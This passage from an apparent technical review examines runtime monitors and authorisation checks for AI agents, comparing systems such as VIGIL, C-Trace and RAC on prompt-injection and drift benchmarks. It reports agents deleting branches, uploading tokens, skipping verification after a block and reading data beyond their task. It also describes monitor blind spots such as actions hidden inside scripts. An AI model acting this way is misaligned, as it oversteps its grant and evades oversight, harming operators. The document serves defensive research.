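AgentSpec's result reflects how Li and colleagues set it up. They gave it the closest rules its interface supported, but deliberately added no memory of earlier events. Wang and colleagues define the conditions in AgentSpec's rules as functions of the whole run so far and implement them as ordinary code, so a programmer could write a condition that searches the earlier events for a validation of M. But AgentSpec's rule language has no built-in terms for order, so someone would have to write and test that code for each rule about order.

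AgentSpec did better in a separate comparison by Kamath and colleagues. Agents running on open-weight models complied with the policy 82.27% of the time with AgentSpec and 37.79% without any safeguard. These figures measure how agents behaved under supervision, so they aren't directly comparable with detection in recorded runs. Kamath and colleagues' own system, Agent-C, reached 100% compliance by checking each call against the rules while the model was still writing it, but that guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down.

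All 47 of Progent's false alarms follow from its design, because they came from harmless calls missing from its list of permitted calls. Few specifications name every safe command. Shi and colleagues built Progent to block actions that the user's task does not need. In their own tests on AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, it cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent can also take some account of earlier steps. For instance, after an agent looks up the user's name on the messaging service Slack, the policy can restrict messages to that name.

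VIGIL's advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo. Across 629 recorded runs, it caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, while the judge caught 297 with 34. On SafeAgentBench, a set of household-robot tasks, VIGIL caught 234 violations and AgentSpec caught 231. Most violations in these two collections are visible in a single action, such as a forbidden command. A company whose rules are mostly simple prohibitions would therefore gain little from checking whole runs. The judge's results may be out of date because Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

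### What VIGIL needs and what it costs

Li and colleagues removed parts of VIGIL to see which mattered. Removing the values inside each call, such as file names and options, lowered recall from 95.8% to 63.9%. The monitor still had the order of the actions but could no longer identify which file an agent had checked or deleted. Removing the structured form that guides the translation of the specification lowered recall only to 90.3%, so tracking values seems to matter more than that part of the translation.

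VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. The language model's translation accounted for 4.05 seconds and the solver for 0.27. Li and colleagues call this "effectively free" and point out that an ordinary command in a coding agent takes 4 to 6 seconds. That description is fair if the translation happens once per run, or if the company stores and reuses each skill's rules. But the rules may use only terms that have already appeared in the run, so a new tool could require another translation. Translating before every call would roughly double the time each command takes.

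### Hidden steps and a lost word

One of the two main causes of VIGIL's errors in the main test is that some actions never appear in the trace. In one run, the policy required an agent to check an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The trace recorded only that the script ran, so VIGIL missed the violation. Recording what scripts do to files would help, but would require sensors inside the sandbox as well as at the tool interface.

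The other is a mistranslated rule. One specification restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk". The solver correctly applied the resulting rule, so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment. An owner who had to authorise the compiled rule, as in Brömme's procedure, might notice the missing word. This would be practical only if the company stored the rules, because nobody could review a new translation for every run.

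Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills from companies including NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 (77%) as violations. They don't report how many violations it missed. They replaced external command-line programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls, so the study shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked.

In one Databricks run, the instructions told the agent to stop if a program was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the program's commands anyway. Other skills in the same package had told it to run those commands but did not mention the version requirement.

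Some of the other violations came from gaps in the instructions. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. Li and colleagues describe six findings in detail and attribute them all to faulty instructions or to agents ignoring instructions, with no attacker involved. A security team can use such alerts to find deviations, but they are poor evidence of intrusion.

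### Data-protection duties as rules

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies the same approach to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Its monitor, C-Trace, records six kinds of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels each event with the categories of personal data involved, such as email addresses, and the purpose, such as customer support or marketing.

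Four rules then apply to the sequence of events:

- **Consent:** the agent may use personal data for a purpose only after consent for that purpose, unless the policy exempts it.
- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be one that the company has declared.
- **Data minimisation:** a tool call may contain only the data that its purpose needs.
- **Erasure:** after a person asks the company to delete their data, the agent may not disclose that person's data again.

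One test case is a shopping agent that can send marketing emails. A customer writes that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign them up. The agent tries to send the email, and C-Trace blocks it because the trace contains no consent event. Only the application's own consent system, such as an opt-in form, can create that event, so the customer's claim is not enough. The source requirement in the approval rule likewise prevents a claim of approval from counting as approval.

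C-Trace removes a blocked call from the trace it uses for later decisions but keeps it in a separate audit trace, so a reviewer can still examine the attempt.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the researchers configured them to carry out requests without refusing. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones. Without a monitor, every attempt to bypass consent succeeded against the shop and bank agents. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, stopped almost none of these attempts because it checks each message without considering earlier consent.

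When every event was labelled correctly, no attack succeeded and C-Trace raised no false alarms. Kahani and colleagues say the first result holds by construction, because the rules block any violation that is recorded correctly in the trace. This result confirms that the rules work as written, but it does not show how well C-Trace would perform in practice, where software has to extract the data categories from ordinary language.

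They therefore introduced errors into the extraction. The first four result columns below show the percentage of violations that C-Trace missed when the extractor dropped each data category with 10% probability. The last column comes from a separate test in which the extractor wrongly added categories at the same rate.

| Agent | Consent | Undeclared purpose | Excess data | Erasure | False alarms |
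|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 5% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Airline | 7% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Hospital | 10% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| Bank | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

A dropped category can hide a violation. If the extractor misses the email address in a marketing call, the call appears to involve no personal data, so the consent rule never applies. When the extractor dropped half the categories, C-Trace missed up to 60% of the violations of one rule.

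The zeros for undeclared purposes offer limited reassurance. The errors affected only the data categories, so the test doesn't show what would happen if C-Trace got the purpose wrong. The errors were also random, whereas an attacker could look for wording that the extractor reliably misses.

### Why a broken rule is not yet a legal breach

In the marketing case, C-Trace detected that the agent tried to use an email address for marketing without an earlier consent event. This is a technical deviation from the company's rule, but the trace may not contain the facts needed to determine whether sending the email would have broken the law.

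Consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to process personal data. The bank in the tests has a legal duty to check its customers' identities, so it does not need their consent to do so. The right to erasure also has exceptions, for example when the law requires a company to keep certain records. Kahani and colleagues allow a company to add such exemptions to its policy. If the company leaves one out, C-Trace will report a deviation when the agent does something lawful. A company may also choose rules that are stricter than the law, and breaking one of those may have no legal consequence.

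Writing the rules also requires interpreting the law. Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as "one reasonable reading" of the GDPR. As a check, they gave a small language model the text of the relevant articles and asked it to judge 251 runs that their own test had classified as violations. The model agreed in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. They attribute this gap to real uncertainty about when a company needs fresh consent to use a support channel for another purpose. A small language model can't reliably stand in for a court, but the disagreement shows that the choice of rule can decide whether a run counts as a violation.

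A run can also pass all four rules and still break the law. As printed, the consent rule requires only an earlier consent for the same purpose. It doesn't check whether the person has since withdrawn that consent, which the GDPR allows at any time. It also doesn't tie the consent to a particular person, which is harmless in a conversation with one customer but not in a workflow that handles many. The rules also omit duties that can't be checked from a single conversation, such as notifying the authorities of a data breach.

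Brömme makes the same distinction for workflow monitoring in general. A deviation from a testable rule can support a later compliance assessment, but it does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law. In the marketing case, the monitor should therefore report the attempted email, the version of the rule and the missing consent record. The company's lawyers can then check whether another legal ground applied.

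## Checking authority as it passes from step to step

When the agent in the running example makes its privileged call, the cloud provider checks the agent's credential and changes the settings. This shows that the agent had technical permission, but as Brömme writes, "Technical success does not prove authorization." The agent had authority for this task only if someone entitled to order the change had ordered it.

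*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents widen this gap. The person who wants the task done, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be separate. The service can therefore learn little from a valid credential about who wanted the action. A rule about the order of events can require an approval before the call, but it doesn't establish whose authority the agent is using or how far that authority extends.

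### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that has legitimate power and uses it for someone who lacks that power. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

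The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy considered making it check file names, but the list of sensitive files would keep growing, and some users had a right to write to the directory that held the billing file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had that capability.

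*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. All four can easily hold when the deputy is an agent. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who can't open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary from an agent that can.

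The requester can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models are particularly susceptible to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. In the running example, Agent B might treat Agent A's message as a legitimate order even if Agent A had only repeated a passage from the external document.

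Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are commonly used to build agents. All three restrict which tools an agent may call, but none by default checks whether the values in a call are authorised, which leaves that check to the developer. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's checker blocked the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts.

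Such a list helps when a value is always forbidden, but it helps less with an assistant that needs to search email for some tasks and not for others.

### What a monitor needs to know about authority

Brömme proposes checking each interaction against an authority relation that covers the actor, the principal, the tool or counterparty, the data, the time and, where relevant, the purpose. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the actor works.

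A scheduling task shows why all of these matter. It comes from Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, who call their system RAC. Alice asks her company's assistant to find free meeting slots by looking at her calendar. It may not read related messages, change anything or contact anyone. The authority relation for this task might read:

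| Element | Scheduling task |
|---|---|
| Actor | The company's assistant, with no right to delegate |
| Principal | Alice |
| Tool or counterparty | The calendar tool; no other people or agents |
| Data | Alice's calendar |
| Time | This session |
| Purpose | Finding available slots |

The assistant reads the calendar and finds some slots. It then searches Alice's email for context, infers a conflict, and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. Its standing permissions cover the calendar, email and messaging tools, so every call passes an ordinary permission check. Zhang and colleagues call this authorisation drift: a workflow exceeds the authority granted for it through steps that are each technically permitted.

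Alice presumably may read her own email and write to her colleagues, so the assistant gained no privilege that she lacked, and this isn't a confused deputy under the four conditions above. But she hadn't delegated those powers for this task. A monitor that compared the assistant's actions with Alice's permissions would therefore miss the deviation. To detect it, the monitor has to compare those actions with the narrower permissions she granted for the task.

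### Drift without an attacker

Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models.

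In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already had the contact record it needed, but could also search private customer history and a manager's mailbox. The models that completed the most tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models, took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift.

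These rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, and Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They planted the temptations and kept a task only if agents gave in during at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models they used for those trials, had the highest drift rate in the results, which may partly reflect how the tasks were selected.

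*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far less drift in single agents than in those directed by a supervising agent. It used 600 office tasks in which the user explicitly reserved some actions, such as issuing a payment, until after approval. Agents working alone took a reserved action in about 0.4% of tasks. When a supervising agent split up the work and passed it down, the rate was 11.7%, and it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. When the user's restriction got lost, this happened at the first handover in more than 70% of cases.

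The two benchmarks used different models and measured different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap for single agents is plausible. Many of the limits Cao and colleagues tested were matters of professional judgement, such as not reading more than a task needs, while Xu and colleagues tested limits the user had stated. A monitor can also check stated limits much more easily, as long as it doesn't depend on the agents to pass them on.

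### How RAC carries authority forward

RAC runs in the controller, the software between the agent and its tools, and checks each call before it takes effect. Its central idea is the authorisation basis, which is the authority still available to a workflow after the steps already accepted. Alice's task would go as follows:

1. **Set the starting basis.** A trusted authorisation system supplies Alice's grant. It covers reading her calendar and working out availability, with delegation and contact with others forbidden.
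2. **Rebuild the proposed call.** The assistant proposes to read the calendar. The controller takes the tool, arguments and user from its own data and ignores the assistant's explanation of why the call is allowed.
3. **Check and accept it.** The call passes the ordinary permission check and falls within the basis, so the controller sends it.
4. **Verify the output.** The controller links the result to the step that produced it, a digest of its content and the resource it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this link an anchor. Later steps may rely on the result only if the anchor matches what the controller itself observed.
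5. **Narrow the basis.** RAC works out what may follow from the calendar data. Here, the assistant may use it only to derive available slots.
6. **Block the email search.** The search passes the ordinary permission check, but the basis doesn't include it. The email thread is also missing from both the grant and the anchors of earlier outputs. RAC stops the call before it reaches the email server.

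Narrowing means keeping only what two sets have in common. For resources, the rule is:

Res(B_i) = Res(B_i⁻) ∩ Cont_res(e_i)

B_i⁻ is the basis before step e_i, B_i is the basis after it, and Cont_res(e_i) is the set of resources that the company's configuration lets later steps use. The same rule applies to actions and purposes, and conditions such as "contact nobody" can only become stricter, so an accepted step can never add authority. If the configuration sets no narrower limit, the old basis carries over unchanged.

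A resource must also have a valid origin, because the agent isn't entitled to use a resource just because it exists. For example, if a generated note mentions an email thread, the company's registry may confirm that the thread is real, but RAC accepts the thread only if the grant covers it or a verified earlier output carries it. Without this check, an attacker could bring any resource into the workflow by mentioning it in a document.

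A blocked step provides no basis or anchor for later steps. If the assistant next proposes a message to Alice's colleagues and cites the email search as its reason, RAC finds no accepted search to support it. The monitor should still keep the blocked attempt in its own records. Brömme treats repeated attempts to reach the same restricted resource after a refusal as a separate kind of deviation.

Zhang and colleagues combine these checks into one condition, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

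Consistent(e_i) ≡ LocalAllow(e_i) ∧ ValidOrigin(e_i) ∧ [(pred_i = ⊥ ∧ RootOK(e_i, G)) ∨ (pred_i ≠ ⊥ ∧ ValidLineage(e_i))] ∧ NoMorePermissive(e_i, B_i⁻)

Step e_i is consistent if the ordinary permission check allows it, every resource it uses has a valid origin, and it stays within the inherited basis. It must also either start directly from the grant G or continue from an accepted step in the same session. The symbol pred_i stands for that earlier step, and ⊥ means there isn't one.

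The condition is only as reliable as the data in it, so RAC limits where each field may come from:

| Field | Accepted source | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (the user) | Authenticated session | The model's explanation or a tool's output |
| Tool | The controller's own view of the call | A description in ordinary language |
| Action | The tool's manifest (its formal description) and the configured action profile | The agent's label for the action |
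| Resource | Typed arguments and registered identifiers | A mention in free text |
| Resource origin | The grant or a verified anchor | An origin claimed in text |
| Purpose | A fixed purpose code tied to the grant | A free-text purpose |
| Delegation | The grant and the controller's state | The agent's claim that it may delegate |
| Conditions | The grant's limits and runtime data | Conditions stated in a prompt |
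| Input anchors | Anchors that the controller has verified | Anchors reported only by a tool |
| Earlier step | The controller's record of accepted steps | The agent's account of what came before |

The table applies the source requirement in the approval rule to every field that matters for security.

### How well RAC worked

Zhang and colleagues first tested RAC on TraceBench, a set of 1,248 constructed workflows, of which 1,008 should be blocked and 240 allowed. They then had a language model write 300 plans without telling it about RAC, and replayed the plans as fixed sequences of calls. The simple baselines used a list of allowed tools, a history of the resources already accepted, or both.

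| System | Constructed violations missed (of 1,008) | Violations blocked in model-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 0 | 207 of 223 (92.8%) |
| Tool list and resource history | 509 | 163 of 237 (68.8%) |
| Resource history | 624 | 163 of 243 (67.1%) |
| Tool list | 789 | 80 of 237 (33.8%) |

Like C-Trace's perfect result, the zero shows that the code follows its specification, but not how many real cases of drift it would catch. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same conditions that RAC enforces. They fixed the answers before running RAC, which rules out adjusting them to its output, but a correct implementation should still score perfectly.

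Some of the 509 misses may come from checking too few fields rather than from a lack of history. A monitor that kept no history but compared each call with the full grant would also have blocked the search, because Alice's grant doesn't include email. None of the baselines did this. The strongest one checked tools and resources but not purposes, conditions or delegation, so it was bound to miss violations that involved only those.

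History does matter in other cases. Suppose a grant lets an agent read a salary file and post updates to a team channel. Each action is within the grant, but the company may not want salary data in the channel. RAC can prevent this by removing posting from the basis once the agent has read the salary file. RAC can also use history to let the agent use a file created during the run, which the grant could not have named in advance. Comparing RAC with a baseline that checks every field of each call against the grant would show how often history changes the outcome.

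The model-written plans are a better test because RAC's designers didn't write them. The totals in the last column differ because the systems did not all reach the same decisions in the replay. With no monitor, the replay reached all 293 violations, and using that total for both systems is fairer than comparing the two percentages in the table. RAC let through 16 of the 293 (5%), and the strongest baseline let through 74 (25%).

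Zhang and colleagues scored only decisions that followed from explicit facts about the tool calls, and left out ambiguous ones. Neither RAC nor the baselines blocked any of the permitted calls that remained. Misses and false alarms would probably both be most common among the ambiguous decisions.

In most of RAC's 16 misses, a plan referred to earlier notes or outputs whose trust status was incomplete in the replay data. Zhang and colleagues blame the software that prepared the data. This is a little odd, since RAC is supposed to block a step when it lacks the evidence to judge it. The fault may well be outside the checking rules, but a company would need similar software to connect RAC to its own tools, so similar misses could occur in use.

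A third test used a real file server in a sandbox. It covered 14 plans, six of them written by hand, with 29 steps in total. RAC made the expected decision every time and stopped nine calls before they reached the server. Without RAC, five unsafe changes to files went ahead. In one plan, the agent had permission to read a project file and summarise it, then tried to write the result to an outgoing shared folder. The test confirms that RAC can stop a real call in time, but 29 steps are too few to estimate an error rate.

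Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median check took 0.118 milliseconds, and 99% took less than 0.377 milliseconds. These times exclude permanent storage and calls to a remote policy service, both of which a company would probably need.

### Where the grant comes from

RAC relies on the grant being correct. If Alice's grant had mistakenly included her mailbox, RAC would have allowed the email search and treated its results as a sound basis for later steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAC doesn't check whether a grant is broader than the task needs, and they leave writing the grant to another system. Writing it may be the hardest part of the problem, because people make requests in ordinary language and rarely list the permissions they are withholding.

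Xu and colleagues tested one way to produce a grant. A separate language model read only the user's request and the list of tools, then assigned each tool a scope and one of three levels: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed in this task. The resulting checks separated required actions from reserved ones with 97.7% to 99.2% balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally. The users in that test stated their limits clearly, so the method might do worse on the unstated limits that Cao and colleagues studied.

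Mellafe Zuvic would reject this method. He argues that no part of a policy should ever come from a model's output, because an injected instruction could corrupt the policy along with the call. The risk is smaller when the model never reads outside documents, but it still reads tool descriptions, which an attacker might have written. For high-impact tools, a company could have the user confirm the grant before the run starts. This would be less convenient, and Alice might approve the grant without reading it.

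The middle level, "allowed after approval", also fills a gap in RAC. Because RAC's basis can only narrow, there is no obvious way to handle an approval that gives an agent new authority during a run. Zhang and colleagues say the email search would need separate authorisation, but don't describe how to add it to a session already under way. In the running example, the grant could include the privileged call from the start, on condition that an analyst approves it.

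Authority can also end early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting the agents if a permission is withdrawn during a task. RAC repeats the ordinary permission check before each call, so it would detect that the company had removed the assistant's access to the calendar. Its description includes no way to detect that Alice had cancelled the task if the assistant still had access.

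### When narrowing blocks legitimate work

Passing an increasingly narrow policy along a chain of agents can stop them from doing their jobs. Xu and colleagues compared this approach with checking every call against the policy derived from the user's original request. The narrowing policy prevented every reserved action, but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Checking against the original policy blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, but let some reserved actions through, partly because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation.

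This result doesn't transfer directly to RAC. In the test, the delegating agents chose how much to narrow the policy and often removed powers that later agents needed. RAC takes its limits from configuration and verified outputs, so a model can't narrow the basis on a guess. But whoever writes the configuration can make the same mistake, especially when a workflow's later steps are hard to predict.

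RAC's prototype also blocks any step that draws on the outputs of more than one earlier step. An agent that is allowed to read two reports therefore can't write a summary that combines them. The running example would have the same problem if the privileged call used both the risk assessment and the approval as inputs. One way to avoid this would be to put everything the call needs in the approval record, so that the call draws on only one earlier step.

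Allowing several predecessors requires a rule for combining their bases, and neither obvious rule works well. Suppose the basis from one report covers only finance data and the basis from the other covers only personnel data. Their intersection is empty, so using it keeps the summary blocked. Using their union allows the summary, but might also let the agent send personnel data to someone cleared only for finance. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest tracking the origin of each resource separately after the merge.

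### Actions outside the controller

RAC's guarantee covers only actions that pass through the controller, so full coverage requires every action to pass through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. Like the monitors described earlier, RAC therefore misses calls made directly with a leaked credential and changes made inside a permitted script. Zhang and colleagues recommend routing file, program and network access through the same controller, or restricting that access with a sandbox.

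A monitor that only reports deviations could apply the same checks to its records after the calls have run. RAC blocks the unauthorised email search, but this monitor would need to handle the case where the search has already succeeded and later steps use its results. Following RAC's rule, the monitor should keep the search in the trace but give it no authority to pass on. Every later step that depends on the search would then count as unsupported, even if the agent had permission to carry out that step.

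## What a finding may claim and why intent is left out

After the monitor marks the approval Unobserved, it has to report this to people who may suspend the agent, phone the analyst or do nothing. Most of them won't have examined the trace, so Brömme specifies what a finding must contain so that they can separate what the records support from what the monitor assumed.

### The ten fields

Brömme gives a finding ten fields. Only the origin hypothesis, which names a possible source of the deviation, is optional.

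Suppose the approval log was working and the company still applies version 1.3 of its policy to this run. For the call at 16:10, the fields might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Window | From the start of the run at 15:40 to the call at 16:10 |
| Expectation | AI-GOV-07, version 1.3: one signed approval of this exact call before the gateway releases it |
| Observation | The gateway's record of the call; the approval log for the window, which has no matching entry |
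| Deviation | Unobserved mandatory event |
| Origin hypothesis | Empty, because the monitor has not traced a path from the suspicious document to the call |
| Support | Digests of both records, the result of the match, and status messages showing that the log was running |
| Evidence status | Approval Unobserved; visibility Sufficient; sources on separate servers; no conflict between them |
| Impact | High: the call changed production cloud settings |
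| Assumptions | The log would have captured an approval; the clocks agree within the permitted error |
| Limitation | Does not prove that nobody approved the call elsewhere, that the document caused it, or that either agent meant harm |

The last two fields are easy to confuse. If an assumption is false, the finding may be wrong. The limitation covers what would remain unproven even if every assumption held.

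When an approval event is missing, there is no record of it to put in the observation field, so the monitor has to cite the records around the gap. In practice it would also add identifiers for the finding and the run, its own version, the time of issue and a status. Brömme sets no scale for evidence status or impact, so two companies could fill in those fields quite differently.

### An alert that claims too much

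A security product might summarize the same facts as "The agent was compromised and evaded approval," but the monitor doesn't have the evidence to support either claim.

| Words in the alert | What the monitor has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent" | A call made with remediation-agent-02's credential | Evidence that this agent made the call, and that nobody else was using its credential |
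| "was compromised" | A suspicious passage in a document | Evidence that the passage changed what either agent did |
| "evaded" | A call with no recorded approval | Evidence that the agent knew of the requirement and acted to avoid it |
| "approval" | A working log with no matching entry | Evidence that nobody approved the call by telephone or in another system |

An accurate alert is hardly longer and just as urgent: "Privileged call at 16:10 with remediation-agent-02's credential. No approval in the log, which had no known fault. Policy requires one." A team that believes the first version may rebuild the agent and never check the gateway. If the cause was that somebody had switched off the approval step there, the next run will skip approval too.

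### The seven classes of deviation

Brömme sorts deviations into seven classes and limits what a monitor may conclude from each. The examples here come from the running workflow.

| Class | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved mandatory event | A working log contains no approval | There is a gap in the process or in its records | Whether anyone gave approval |
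| Sequence deviation | The service records the approval at 16:15, after the call | The run broke the required order | Whether anyone acted maliciously, or one step caused another |
| Unauthorised interaction | Agent A contacts a database outside its permitted relations | The agent broke the interaction policy, if its identity and the policy version are reliable | Why it made contact |
| Behavioural escalation | After a refusal, the agent tries the same change through another tool | The agent circumvented a restriction, if no rule allows such retries | Whether it treated the refusal as final |
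| Evidence conflict | The agent reports a failed call, but the gateway and the cloud provider recorded it | The records are inconsistent | Which source is correct |
| Evidence-path anomaly | The approval log has a gap in its numbering | The monitor's view is impaired, so results that depend on it are weaker | Whether someone caused the gap deliberately |
| Source-associated deviation | A deviation follows a suspicious document, with a traceable path between them | The document may have influenced the run | Whether it caused the deviation |

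One event can fall into several classes. If the approval came after the call and a path leads back to the document, the event is both a sequence deviation and a source-associated deviation. Brömme would link the two findings through a shared identifier but keep them separate, because merging them could lead readers to conclude that an agent was compromised. A dashboard that counts findings will therefore overstate the number of incidents. The paper leaves grouping findings into incidents to later work.

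Behavioural escalation comes closest to a judgement about purpose, since "circumvention" in ordinary speech implies that someone meant to get around an obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such cases from the company's coding agent. In one, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. In the other, it hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An agent could do either of these things while only trying to finish its task.

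An agent that tries again after a block may be following instructions. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer route. A company using such a system has to define which second attempts count as escalation, or it will get a finding whenever the agent follows that instruction.

### Why the monitor does not infer intent

At 16:10, at least five explanations fit the records:

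- Text in the document led an agent to skip the approval.
- Someone had disabled the approval step in the gateway during a test and forgotten to restore it.
- The company permits emergency changes without prior approval, but nobody wrote that exception into the rule.
- The analyst approved the call, and the record has not arrived yet.
- The approval software had frozen, so the analyst approved by telephone.

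The gateway's entry and the missing approval record are the same under all five explanations. More records could narrow the list; for example, the gateway's configuration history would show whether a step had been disabled. But no number of observations will establish motive, because they have no field for it. Even if the first explanation is right, the hostile motive belongs to whoever wrote the text, and the agent may have treated that text as a legitimate order.

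A trace can also mislead investigators about which component was at fault. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents ran on Windows for six developers at one company. Several programs handle a command before it runs, and any of them can alter it. For example, one Windows shell stops reading at the first line break, so if an agent puts a change on the first line and a check of that change on the second, only the change runs. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Judging failures from the trace alone put the blame on the language model in 95.1% of cases, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half of them.

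These were software failures rather than security deviations, and the rates could be very different on other systems. Still, if a reader of the trace so often blames the wrong component, a conclusion about that component's motives has little evidence to support it.

Intent is hard to label even when researchers can examine the suspicious object itself. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects 182,699 records about agent skills and gives each the most cautious label its source supports. It labels 8,779 as malicious and 29,840 as uncertain.

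### The case for considering purpose

A detector that ignores purpose altogether can misjudge a call, because identical calls can be right in one run and wrong in another. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "pay the bill from bills.txt". The agent reads an account number that it has never used before from an untrusted file and sends money to it. If an attacker had planted the account number, the record of where it came from would look much the same. The payment is legitimate because the user asked for it, so *Agent-Sentry* has a language model compare such calls with the user's request.

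Anthropic found the same problem when it tested its classifier. The version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages reduced these mistaken blocks.

Some companies sell products on this basis. Lasso's *Introducing Intent Security* presents a product that compares an agent's actions with the user's objective and past behaviour. If a user requests a code upload and the agent exports a PDF, the product treats this as a mismatch. Lasso claims the product can block risky actions in under 50 milliseconds, with a false-positive rate as low as 0.07%, but gives no test data for either figure. Darktrace, another security company, makes a broader claim in *When Guardrails Break* (Carignan, 2026), which describes detection that learns normal activity and then evaluates the "risk, intent,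 and context" of deviations. It also gives no results.

Security teams also have to decide which findings to handle first, and an attack in progress seems more urgent than a mistake. Some models write out their reasoning, which might contain signs of a hostile plan. Anthropic considers monitoring that reasoning a useful complement to checking actions, since it could catch a model whose actions look harmless. But the reasoning is still the agent's own account of itself. Anthropic's action classifier ignores the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

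### A stated task and a hidden motive

Much of this disagreement comes from using "intent" to mean two different things. In research on checking agents' actions, it usually means the task the user stated. *AttriGuard* (2026) calls a tool call "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, and "observation-driven" if outside content influenced it more than the task warrants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) compares each call with the request. In one example, a user asks the agent to request $30, but the agent proposes a tool that sends money. A checker can find this mismatch from the request and the call, without inferring what the agent wanted.

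A company can record a stated task, including who gave it, when and in what words. It can also turn the task into a fixed purpose code, as in the RAC system described earlier. Brömme's authority relation includes purpose. A monitor can therefore report that a call falls outside the recorded task without claiming anything about motive.

Deciding whether a call fits the task is still difficult. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes an early system that used a language model to check whether each action served the user's goals, and acknowledges that weaker models might do worse and that attackers might adapt. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which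 did not clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested the common shortcut of measuring how far outside content influenced a call. They built 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The action and the permission are identical, yet the second version looked more like an attack in all 24 cases with both of the language models used for scoring.

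Unauthorised transfers scored worse on average than authorised ones, so the score did contain some information about attacks. But moving the account number changed the score more, on average, than changing the recipient to someone the user had not authorised. With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the method caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other. The cases are few and constructed, so these percentages may not carry over to real workflows. But in real workflows too, the source of a value doesn't determine who authorised its use.

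A semantic analyser's assessment of whether a call fits the task belongs in the support field as an evidence claim, with the analyser's version and known error rates. The finding should not restate it as a claim about what the agent intended.

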